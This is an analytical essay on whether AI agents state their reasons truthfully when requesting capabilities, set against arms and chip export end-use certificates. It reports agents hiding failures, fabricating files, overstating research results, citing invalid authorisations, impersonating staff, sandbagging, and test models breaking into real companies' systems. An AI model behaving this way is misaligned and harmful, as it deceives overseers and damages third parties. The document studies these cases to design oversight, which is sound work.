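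AI companies already vet some of their customers, much as governments vet validated buyers. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is dual-use, because security teams can use it to test their own systems and criminals can use it to break into other people's. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme for vetted security workers. By April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company had shifted its emphasis from restricting what its models could do to verifying who could use their most sensitive capabilities. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

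OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May. Ordinary users got GPT‑5.5 with its standard restrictions. Vetted defenders got the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware or checking that a repair had fixed a flaw. A smaller group, under stronger verification, got GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for authorised attacks that companies commission to find weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less, so the 'extra' access mainly gave users permission to do more, rather than a more skilled model.

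OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw in widely used web software. The ordinary version refused to write a working attack on it, while the version for vetted defenders wrote the code. The defenders' version refused to run that code against a live website, but GPT‑5.5‑Cyber built a tool to do it and tested the tool on a vulnerable server of its own. The request named the website but gave no evidence that its owner had agreed. At that level, the earlier vetting of the user largely took the place of a declared purpose.

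A vetted defender still can't use the model to steal passwords, deploy malware or attack a third party's systems, just as a validated buyer may receive only listed goods for permitted uses. OpenAI also monitors for misuse. From June 2026, it required individuals using its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, since anyone who stole a vetted account would gain its access. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems had such protection, in which case OpenAI again relies on a customer's statement.

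The model stays on OpenAI's computers, so the company can monitor its use in a way that an exporter can't monitor a machine tool. The code the model writes is more like an exported good, because the user can run it elsewhere. An identity check on its own establishes only who the user is. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about users' identities, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

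OpenAI set tighter limits on its next model, Astra. In September 2026, it said only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for its cyber capabilities. The company said its additional safety work was meant to stop malicious users from abusing Astra and to stop Astra from taking unauthorised actions by itself.

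Vetting users helps with abuse by people but does little about a model that exceeds its instructions. In July, according to Fortune (2026), models that OpenAI was testing independently planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. The user was OpenAI, which would have passed any identity check. Planted instructions create a similar problem, because an agent that follows them makes its requests through a vetted user's account.

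## Whether AI agents state their reasons truthfully

Vetting a user doesn't establish whether the user's agent truthfully states why it wants a capability. Experiments so far suggest that agents often describe their conduct frankly when nothing depends on the answer, but do so less often when the truth would mean admitting failure or giving up on a task. Most of these experiments measured what agents reported after acting or wrote while working, so they are only indirect evidence of whether agents state their reasons truthfully when requesting a capability.

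### Four ways a declared purpose can be wrong

Suppose the finance agent asks to export the customer ledger and gives a reason. The reason could be wrong in any of these ways:

- The agent lies. It wants the ledger for something else, and writes "to reconcile November invoices" because that will get the request approved.
- The stated reason didn't drive the choice. Perhaps the model chose the export tool because similar tasks in its training used one.
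- The agent is sincerely mistaken, for example about what the export tool does.
- The agent sincerely pursues a planted purpose. An invoice contains an instruction to copy the ledger for an audit, and the agent truthfully writes "for the audit".

Training an agent to be candid could reduce lying, but a candid agent can still make a mistake or follow a planted instruction. Even then, its candour can help a reviewer catch the problem. If the agent gave "for the audit" as its reason, the reviewer would have grounds to refuse, because the accountant never mentioned an audit. This doesn't work if the planted text also specifies what reason to give.

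Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, separate what an agent believes from what it intends to do. They propose allowing an action only if

(T_B × T_I) / R_P ≥ θ

Here T_B is the trust in the agent's beliefs, T_I is the trust in its intentions, R_P is the damage the action could do, and θ is a safety margin, typically above 1. Suppose a company scores the risk of the ledger export at 0.5 and sets the margin at 1.5. An agent that scores 0.9 for both kinds of trust gets a ratio of 0.81 / 0.5, or 1.62, and may export the file. If it then reads an invoice from an unknown supplier, the score for its beliefs might drop to 0.3. The ratio would then fall to 0.54, which blocks the export even though the agent is as honest as before.

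### Agents that misreport their work

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested agents built on 11 models on 200 tasks in which something was broken or missing. The instructions were ordinary and never encouraged lying. For example, an agent might have to answer a medical question from an attached file when its tool for reading files didn't work. Another AI model judged whether the agent's final answer disclosed the problem.

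| Problem | What counted as deception | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool broken | Answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| File lacks the information | Answering without saying so | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| File unreadable, similar file nearby | Silently using the similar file | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
| No tool for downloading a file | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 30% to 97.5% |
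| File to download doesn't exist | Not reporting that it was missing | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |

When some agents failed to download a file, they made one up and saved it under the requested name. They did this in 22.3% of runs without a download tool and 45.0% of runs where the file didn't exist. The researchers counted a made-up file as honest if the file or the agent's answer contained any hint that it was synthetic. GPT-5 often made up files but labelled them as synthetic, which kept its dishonesty rate low.

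Guo and colleagues define deception by comparing two judgements of the same run:

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

The function Φ equals 1 if the agent appears to have achieved the goal g, and 0 if it doesn't. A run is deceptive if the agent's final report, R, indicates success but the full record of what it did, τ, shows failure. This definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, and Guo and colleagues think the behaviour can arise without one. Training favours answers that look helpful and complete, and an error message in the middle of a task carries no penalty. But ignorance can't explain every case, because one agent gave a specific dose after its log contained the line "Dose found: None".

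Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options, which left little room to report a failure. When the researchers dropped that requirement for three of the more deceptive models, the share of runs that hid the failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95.0% to 72.5% and from 87.5% to 52.5%. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problems also helped, but they still hid the problem in 25% to 50% of runs. A required purpose field creates a pressure similar to that of a fixed answer format, because an agent with no good reason to give must still write something.

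Those models are now more than a year old, but newer ones have also overstated their work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better training method. When they made little progress, both models reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (checkpoints are saved versions of the model being trained). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye found that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", and couldn't tell how much the models were cheating and how much they were confused.

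Fable 5 was more candid about the reruns when describing them at the time than when writing up the results. This is mildly encouraging for requiring a reason before each call, because asking at the time may reveal more than asking for a summary at the end. But Fable 5 didn't need anyone's approval for the reruns, so it may not be as candid when approval depends on the reason it gives.

*DecepEval* (2026) comes closer to the situation at a gate. It compares agents that have an incentive to deceive with agents that don't, and reports more deception with the incentive on all three of its tasks. In one run, an agent could benefit immediately by getting a release registered. It knew the authorisation for the release was no longer valid, but cited it in the request without saying so. The agent hadn't invented the authorisation, so a reviewer who checked only that it existed would have missed that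 it was invalid.

Agents can also lie about who they are. In October 2026, agents in a third-party alignment evaluation probed a research group's website and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. They didn't reach any private data.

### Explanations that don't match the cause

A model can give a false reason without lying if it has no accurate account of what caused its choice. Research on this goes back to a 2023 paper by Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman. Bobadilla and colleagues cite it for the finding that a model's written-out reasoning can misrepresent the reason for its answer.

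*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. It gave models abstract descriptions of situations, asked how they would act, and compared their answers with what they did. Direct answers had almost no predictive value (a score of +0.04) and understated harmful behaviour. Asking each model to compare two situations raised the score to +0.22. Asking about AI assistants in general, instead of the model itself, gave +0.16 and removed most of the understatement. The models' answers seem to reflect general knowledge about AI assistants more than self-knowledge. An agent filling in a purpose field may likewise write what anyone would expect from an agent in its role, such as "to reconcile November invoices" for a finance agent.

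However, a model may find it easier to explain a call when it can see the whole task than to predict its behaviour from a short description. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments in which models had information about themselves that outsiders lacked, and in which their internal states influenced what they reported. Models may therefore be able to give accurate reasons in some circumstances but not others.

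Researchers can test a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on and seeing whether the agent acts differently. Suppose the finance agent says it needs the export because the tool for looking up single invoices is broken. Researchers could replay the task with the tool repaired. If the agent still asks for the export, the broken tool wasn't the reason, or wasn't the only one. Anthropic used this method to investigate models that had broken into real companies' systems.

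### Models that entered real systems during tests

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In its first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

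The case closest to a sincere mistake involved Claude Opus 4.7. While searching for anything that belonged to its fictional target, the model found a real company with a nearly identical name, downloaded user data and deleted an account. Its reasoning described the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, because the exercise network could reach it and the name matched.

Anthropic replayed this incident with different evidence. In the unaltered version, Opus 4.7 acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old made almost no difference, since the model was already treating the company as real. A banner on the company's system stating that the model had no permission to enter cut the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. A firmer note in the user's turn cut the rate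 to zero. The model therefore seems to have attacked for the reason it stated, that the exercise covered this company, even though the exercise did not.

Questioning could also expose the mistake. Opus 4.7 said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation. But when Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it extended to a real company's systems, the model always conceded that the authorisation didn't extend that far. A gate could ask an agent who authorised a request as well as what the request is for. The harness would need to check the answer, because an agent could cite an expired authorisation, as the one in *DecepEval* did.

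An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was frank about wanting to give up after it accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness prevented the command from working, and it tried seven more times during the session. It also broke into a third party's machine, which it described as part of the exercise.

It is harder to tell whether Claude Mythos 5 stated its reasons truthfully. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model's reasoning described the internet as simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model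 had clearly reasoned that the evidence came from real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

The replays suggest that Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation wasn't the main reason for the upload. Adding more signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. Its belief did have some effect. When a line of output explicitly identified the host as being on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

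It is less clear whether Mythos 5 was lying. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7%. These answers contradict each other, so they can't all be honest reports of what it believed. But Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and found only weak hints of hidden doubt when it examined the model's internal state.

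Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence of what the models had done in any of the four incidents. This gives some confidence in the record of the models' actions, but it doesn't show that their explanations were true. The incidents were also rare, since a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, and unusual, since the models had been instructed to carry out cyberattacks. The search didn't cover a separate incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

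Newer models did better in simulated versions of these tests. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can detect misconduct that isn't visible from its actions alone, but reading that reasoning can also lead them to judge harmful conduct acceptable.

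### When a frank reason leads to refusal

Much of the candour that researchers have observed had no negative consequences for the models. This includes the EPISTEME experiment, where models disclosed their cheating in 44 of the 49 runs in which they cheated. Agents might stop making such admissions if doing so led to their being denied a capability.

Suppose a developer trains the finance agent on practice tasks, with a reward of 1 for each one it finishes. The agent sometimes requests the whole ledger because exporting it is quicker. If it gives that reason, the reviewer approves the request with probability h. If it gives the vaguer reason "to reconcile November invoices", the reviewer approves with probability c. Assume the agent finishes the task if it gets the export and fails otherwise. The frank reason then earns an average reward of h and the vaguer one earns c, so training favours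 the vaguer reason whenever c is greater than h.

If h is 0.2 and c is 0.9, leaving out the admission earns 4.5 times as much. The gate can therefore destroy the candour it relies on, even if neither the developer nor the model intends this. A reviewer who treats admissions more strictly makes the problem worse, because that lowers h and leaves c unchanged.

The same pressure can arise without any training on approvals, since an agent that is refused can reword its next request in the same session. When Anthropic replayed the incidents with Claude Code's auto mode in place, Mythos 5 often tried something similar after being blocked, though Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Auto mode ignores stated reasons, so these replays couldn't show whether the models would have changed their reasons too.

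Developers can also favour less candid agents when they choose which version of a model to release. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and on those tasks rewarded it only for accepting failure. It trained another version without those tasks and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the impossible tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, training on more such tasks reduced the average severity of biased reasoning to about 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

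Some evidence suggests that agents are more candid when it is safe to be. In one of the four incidents, an internal research model's target machine shut down partway through the test. The model went looking for the machine and ended up attacking someone else's. Anthropic replayed the test with a command for ending the task and a promise of no penalty if the model gave a valid reason. Every time, the model gave up within four turns of discovering the shutdown. The private notes from Mythos 5 and the effect of incentives in *DecepEval* also fit this explanation, although neither experiment involved training.

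Other evidence is less worrying. Anthropic searched its training records and found that in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, a model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. These cases didn't become more common as training continued. In the largest group of Mythos 5's cases, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check whether it had broken the rule. Ordinary training evidently doesn't necessarily make such reasoning more common, but a model that must persuade a reviewer has more to gain from changing its stated reason than one whose reasoning has no effect on its reward.

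An agent would gain much less by hiding its reason if the company offered an alternative to refusal. For example, if the finance agent admits that it wants the full ledger for speed, the reviewer could give it an export of only November's records, which would still let it finish the task.

### Training models to admit misconduct

OpenAI has tried to train a model without penalizing it for admitting misbehavior. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a test can therefore keep the reward for cheating and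 earn another for admitting it.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model had a 4.4% chance of breaking an instruction and then failing to confess. The share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher than this if the model followed its instructions in some of the tests. Most missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Training for candour therefore helps less with sincere mistakes than with lying.

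Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect the method to work. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Training for the highest reward then favours the trick. If a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling its judge, an honest confession is still the better choice as long as the judge accepts it more than 50% of the time. The judge probably will, because the model can point to exactly how it cheated.

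OpenAI tested this with writing tasks that specified the number of words in each sentence. The judge that scored the answers was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing numbers such as "(12)" after sentences of the wrong length. The same judge also scored the model's confessions. As training continued, the judge became worse at spotting bad answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its violations.

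These incentives can be reversed when an agent requests a capability. The judge of a confession rewards the model for admitting misconduct, whereas a reviewer may refuse a capability because of such an admission. A model can also show how it cheated on a finished task, but the finance agent can't show what it will do with a file it doesn't have yet. The success of confessions is good evidence that models can learn to admit misconduct when training rewards them for it, but not that they will remain candid when an admission would lead a reviewer to deny them access.

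Confessions also seem to reveal what a model did more reliably than why it did it. In one test, OpenAI told the model that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. The model did worse on this test after a newer round of confession training. Barak and colleagues found that in most of the failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to avoid the threshold, which is the kind of information a declared purpose is supposed to supply.

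*Split Personality Training* trains an honest persona to do the reporting, using a small set of additional weights (the adjustable numbers that determine how a model responds). These weights are inactive while the model does its ordinary work, so training the persona can't change how the model performs. OpenAI's confessions train the same weights that the model uses for its main task, which could in theory make it less capable. *Split Personality Training* also describes earlier work in which training models to admit simple factual mistakes made them more likely to admit hidden objectives.

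A company could give the finance agent a separate persona of this kind and ask it why the agent wanted the export. Keeping the weights separate would protect the persona from the agent's own training, but the company could still make the persona less truthful by training it to give answers that won approval. Confessions have the same weakness, because the agent again has a reason to leave things out if the company later penalises it for what it confesses.

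### An experiment on candour under refusal

Researchers could test whether gates make agents less candid by training three copies of the same model on the same tasks, with the same reward for finishing them. All three would have to give a reason before each call. For the first copy, the harness would record the reasons, but nobody would act on them. For the second, a reviewer would read the reasons and refuse requests in which the model admitted to cheating or overreach. The third would be refused just as often, but by a reviewer that never read the reasons. Comparing the second and third copies would separate the effect of penalising candour from the effect of refusal itself.

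The researchers would then give all three copies new tasks that they could pass only by cheating, as in the EPISTEME experiment, and compare how often each copy cheated and how often it disclosed the cheating in its stated reasons. If the copy whose admissions led to refusal cheated as often as the others but disclosed it less, it would have learned from the gate to hide its reasons. If it cheated less and still disclosed the cheating it did, the refusals would have improved its behaviour. Similar disclosure rates in all three copies would strengthen the case for requiring and recording a purpose.

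Counting admissions wouldn't be enough, because a model could learn to give harmless reasons that had nothing to do with its choices. The researchers would also need to replay some of the calls with the relevant facts changed, as Anthropic did, to see whether the stated reasons caused the actions.

A research group could afford the experiment. With about 60 cheating runs for each copy, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in disclosure from 90% to 70%. About one run in eight involved cheating in the experiment by Bobadilla and colleagues, so at that rate each copy would need roughly 500 runs.

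## Whether a false purpose can be recognised before access is granted

If an agent had learned to hide its reasons, its requests would look like any others. A reviewer could recognise a false purpose only from the wording of the request or from an outside fact that contradicted it. Export officials have dealt with liars for decades, and their cases suggest that the wording seldom exposes a lie, but that outside facts sometimes do if someone independent of the requester collects them.

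### How much an acceptable reason should count

Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is improper, meaning that the requester wants the capability for something the company would refuse. Suppose also that 95% of proper requests carry a reason the reviewer finds acceptable, while the other 5% are vague or badly worded. The value of an acceptable reason then depends on how many improper requests carry one too. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a request with an acceptable reason is improper:

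P(improper | acceptable reason) = p × b / (p × b + (1 − p) × a)

Here p is the share of all requests that are improper, a is the share of proper requests with an acceptable reason, and b is the share of improper requests with one. If b is 90%, the risk that a request with an acceptable reason is improper is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.94905), or about 1 in 1,060, barely lower than the 1 in 1,000 before the reason was read. If b is 10%, the risk falls to about 1 in 9,500.

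For a million requests, the two cases look like this:

| | 90% of improper requests sound acceptable | 10% of improper requests sound acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Improper, acceptable reason | 900 | 100 |
| Proper, acceptable reason | 949,050 | 949,050 |
| Improper, unacceptable reason | 100 | 900 |
| Proper, unacceptable reason | 49,950 | 49,950 |
| Risk when the reason is acceptable | 1 in 1,060 | 1 in 9,500 |
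| Risk when the reason is unacceptable | 1 in 500 | 1 in 57 |

Even in the better case, a reviewer who refused every request with an unacceptable reason would turn away 49,950 proper requests to stop 900 improper ones. An unacceptable reason therefore justifies a closer look more often than a refusal.

How much a reviewer can learn from a stated reason depends on the ratio of b to a. A longer or more fluent reason helps the reviewer only if honest requesters find it easier to write than dishonest ones do, and a language model can write either with the same ease. In the EPISTEME experiment, the stated reasons omitted the cheating in 5 of 49 runs, close to the better case. But those models faced no penalty for admitting it. If an agent learned from refusals to leave out its admissions, or if an attacker supplied the reason along with the instruction, b would rise towards 90%.

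The share of requests that are improper also matters. If 1 request in 10 were improper and 90% of improper requests sounded acceptable, a request that sounded acceptable would still have a slightly less than 1 in 10 chance of being improper. A reviewer would then have reason to investigate every request, however good it sounded.

### How false certificates have passed

People who divert weapons try to sound acceptable, so their requests tend to resemble the worse case. Their end-use statements have got past officials in four main ways.

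Some traffickers forge the papers. Small Arms Survey describes the Otterloo case, in which a broker apparently obtained a blank purchase order from the Panamanian police and forged the signatures on it. The broker used it to send Nicaraguan arms to Colombian rebels. Even a careless forgery can work. A Polish licensing officer approved a sale of weapons that were really for Croatia, on a certificate from the People's Democratic Republic of Yemen, a country that had ceased to exist two years earlier.

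Others buy genuine papers from a corrupt official. In 2003, an authorised representative of Rwanda's defence ministry signed a certificate on the ministry's letterhead that left out the date, the contract number, the supplier and the goods. The holder could fill in whatever a deal required and copy the form to cover several orders. Small Arms Survey calls the episode "pseudo-illicit trafficking", so it shows how easily someone could get the certificate, not that any weapons were diverted. A similar document from Chad cost $2,000.

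A front company gives a false buyer a name and an address. In 2001, a United Nations panel investigating breaches of the arms embargo on Liberia reported on Pecos, a company in Guinea. A broker had arranged for Pecos to buy sub-machine guns held in Uganda. The papers named Guinea as the destination, but a plane took the guns to Liberia.

Finally, a real buyer can sign a genuine certificate and then break the promise. Another United Nations panel, reporting on Sierra Leone in 2000, traced 68 tonnes of weapons that Ukraine had sold to Burkina Faso. Burkina Faso's defence ministry had certified that the weapons were for the country's own forces and would not be re-exported. They arrived in March 1999, and within days most were on their way to Liberia.

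| What was false | Would asking the named signer expose it? | Counterpart at an agent's gate |
|---|---|---|
| The signature | Yes | A request cites an approval that the user never gave |
| The official's good faith | Usually, unless the official has also agreed to confirm it | An employee approves something they have no right to approve |
| The buyer's independence | No, because the front will confirm the order | A sub-agent or outside service acts for somebody else |
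| The promise about later use | No, because the buyer will repeat it | An agent gets data for one task and uses it for another |

According to Small Arms Survey, many arms diversions are possible mainly because of a failure to verify the documents. A harness can verify an agent's claim of approval almost instantly by checking whether the user sent the message the agent cites. Verification is less effective against a front company or a buyer who intends to break a promise, since both will answer a reviewer's questions as an honest buyer would.

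### The Super Micro servers

A recent criminal case involves several of these methods. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers for AI, with conspiring to send its servers to China without a licence. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The account below is the prosecutors'. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets it out, and Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* gives more detail.

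Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives at a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. The servers contained Nvidia chips that required a licence to export to China. Many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

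The declared end user was false from the start. The defendants and Company-1's executives named Company-1 as the end user in records and messages so that Super Micro would approve the orders. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

Super Micro's export compliance team became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and it put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted. Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1 to control what the auditors could access, and helped produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

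The servers were already in China, so the conspirators had to deceive inspectors. They put thousands of dummies, non-working copies of the servers, where Company-1 supposedly stored the real ones. Some were in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. Sun and a broker prepared dummies again before the Commerce Department inspected Company-1's purchases that December. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they moved to the dummies and their boxes. Sun then made false statements to the inspecting officer, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

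On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial should begin in March 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, has cut ties with all three men and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

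If the account is right, the compliance team recognised the warning signs before many of the servers left. It noticed that the buyer's orders were growing, a sign that didn't depend on how well the end-user statement read. The holds failed because people with an interest in the sale could get them lifted. An agent's gate has the same weakness if the agent, or a manager who wants the task finished, can overrule the reviewer without anyone else checking.

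The false leases also show why a thick file can mislead. Suppose each of five supporting documents is half as likely to be in order when a request is improper as when it is proper. If the documents come from five unrelated sources and all are in order, they cut a risk of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 32,000. If one person arranged all five, they are no better evidence than a single document, and the risk falls only to about 1 in 2,000. An agent can write a purpose, a plan, a risk assessment and a summary of the user's wishes in a few seconds, and a reviewer should count them as one piece of evidence.

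### Approved buyers with empty offices

The indictment in the Super Micro case describes no application to sell to China. Reporters have since found reasons to doubt some of the Chinese companies that did go through the government's review. In late 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China if the Commerce Department first checked the companies involved for national security risks. New Matrix passed the check and got permission to build the chips into AI computers.

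*ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), the Turkish edition of a New York Times investigation, describes a visit to New Matrix's registered address. The building was an unfinished shell in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, with cables hanging where the lights should have been. The company was 17 months old, had little trace online and was not listed in the building's directory.

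*爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the investigation, reports that Chinese company records linked New Matrix's owner to a private equity fund that the United States had blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts thought that businesses connected to the fund might have set up New Matrix as a cover, but no government has confirmed this. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that a second approved company also had an empty office, where the receptionist did not know the company's name.

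None of this shows that either company lied about what it would do with the chips. A young company may register an address before it moves in. The chips may also not have shipped. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records that a House of Representatives committee released in November. They list approvals for Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, with each entry marked "Approved, not shipped".

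The case does show what a review of documents can miss. The reporters raised serious doubts just by visiting the address and searching public ownership records. Either step would have given officials a reason to ask more questions before they approved the company. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the newspaper that neither the Commerce Department nor Nvidia seemed to be checking closely enough that buyers kept to the terms of their licences.

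Some of those terms also rely on the recipient. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out a new way of reviewing these exports. One condition in the Federal Register text is that the company receiving the chips must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. An honest company can do this well, but a front company would be screening the people it was created to serve. A harness makes the same mistake if it relies on an agent to say whether the address it wants to write to is safe.

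### Whether reviewers weigh the content of a reason

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer can tell an acceptable reason from an unacceptable one and decides accordingly. Experiments suggest that people often respond to the mere presence of a reason, at least when little is at stake.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter asked each of 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a New York university for permission to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using a photocopier. The request counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

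| Size of request | Agreed with no reason | Agreed with an empty reason | Agreed with a real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

An empty reason worked as well as a real one for a small favour, but for a large favour only a real reason worked better than giving none. The famous small-favour result rests on few people. When given no reason, 9 of 15 agreed, compared with 14 of 15 when given an empty one. That difference of five people could partly be luck.

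In *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) repeated part of the experiment and found that the content of a reason could matter even for small requests. People were less willing to give way to someone who simply didn't want to wait than to someone who felt ill. They evidently listened to the reason and judged whether the person could help it. Langer and colleagues disputed this reading, but both sets of results can be right. People may accept an empty reason that sounds normal and still react to one that sounds selfish.

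A phone app's request for permission resembles an agent's request for a capability. When an iPhone app wants someone's location or contacts, the phone asks the user to allow or refuse it, and the app's developer can add a sentence explaining why. Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) surveyed 772 smartphone users for *The Effect of Developer-Specified Explanations for Permission Requests on Smartphones*. Users were significantly more likely to approve a request with an explanation, but what the explanation said made no significant difference.

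At the time, developers explained only about 19% of such requests, so an explanation might have been a sign of a careful developer. Apple has since made explanations compulsory for access to this kind of data. When every request must include a reason, the presence of one no longer helps to distinguish requests, and only its content can be judged. The same is true for reviewers at a company that makes its agents state a purpose before every call.

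These studies have limits as evidence about gates. The survey asked people what they would do, with no data of their own at risk. Nobody at the photocopier was hiding an improper purpose, so the experiments measured willingness to agree, not the ability to spot a lie. They do suggest that the danger is greatest when the reviewer considers a request small. "To reconcile November invoices" is nearly an empty reason when it comes from a finance agent, but it may be enough for a reviewer who thinks of the ledger export as a small favour. If the prompt began with the number of customers whose bank details were in the file, the same reviewer would be more likely to treat the request as large and ask for a better reason.

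### The November 2026 chip rule

American regulators responded to chip smuggling by relying less on what buyers say. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule should stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The rule makes more exports depend on where the chips are going and who will use their computing power, rather than trying to make end-use statements more convincing.

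Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement applies regardless of the declared purpose. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

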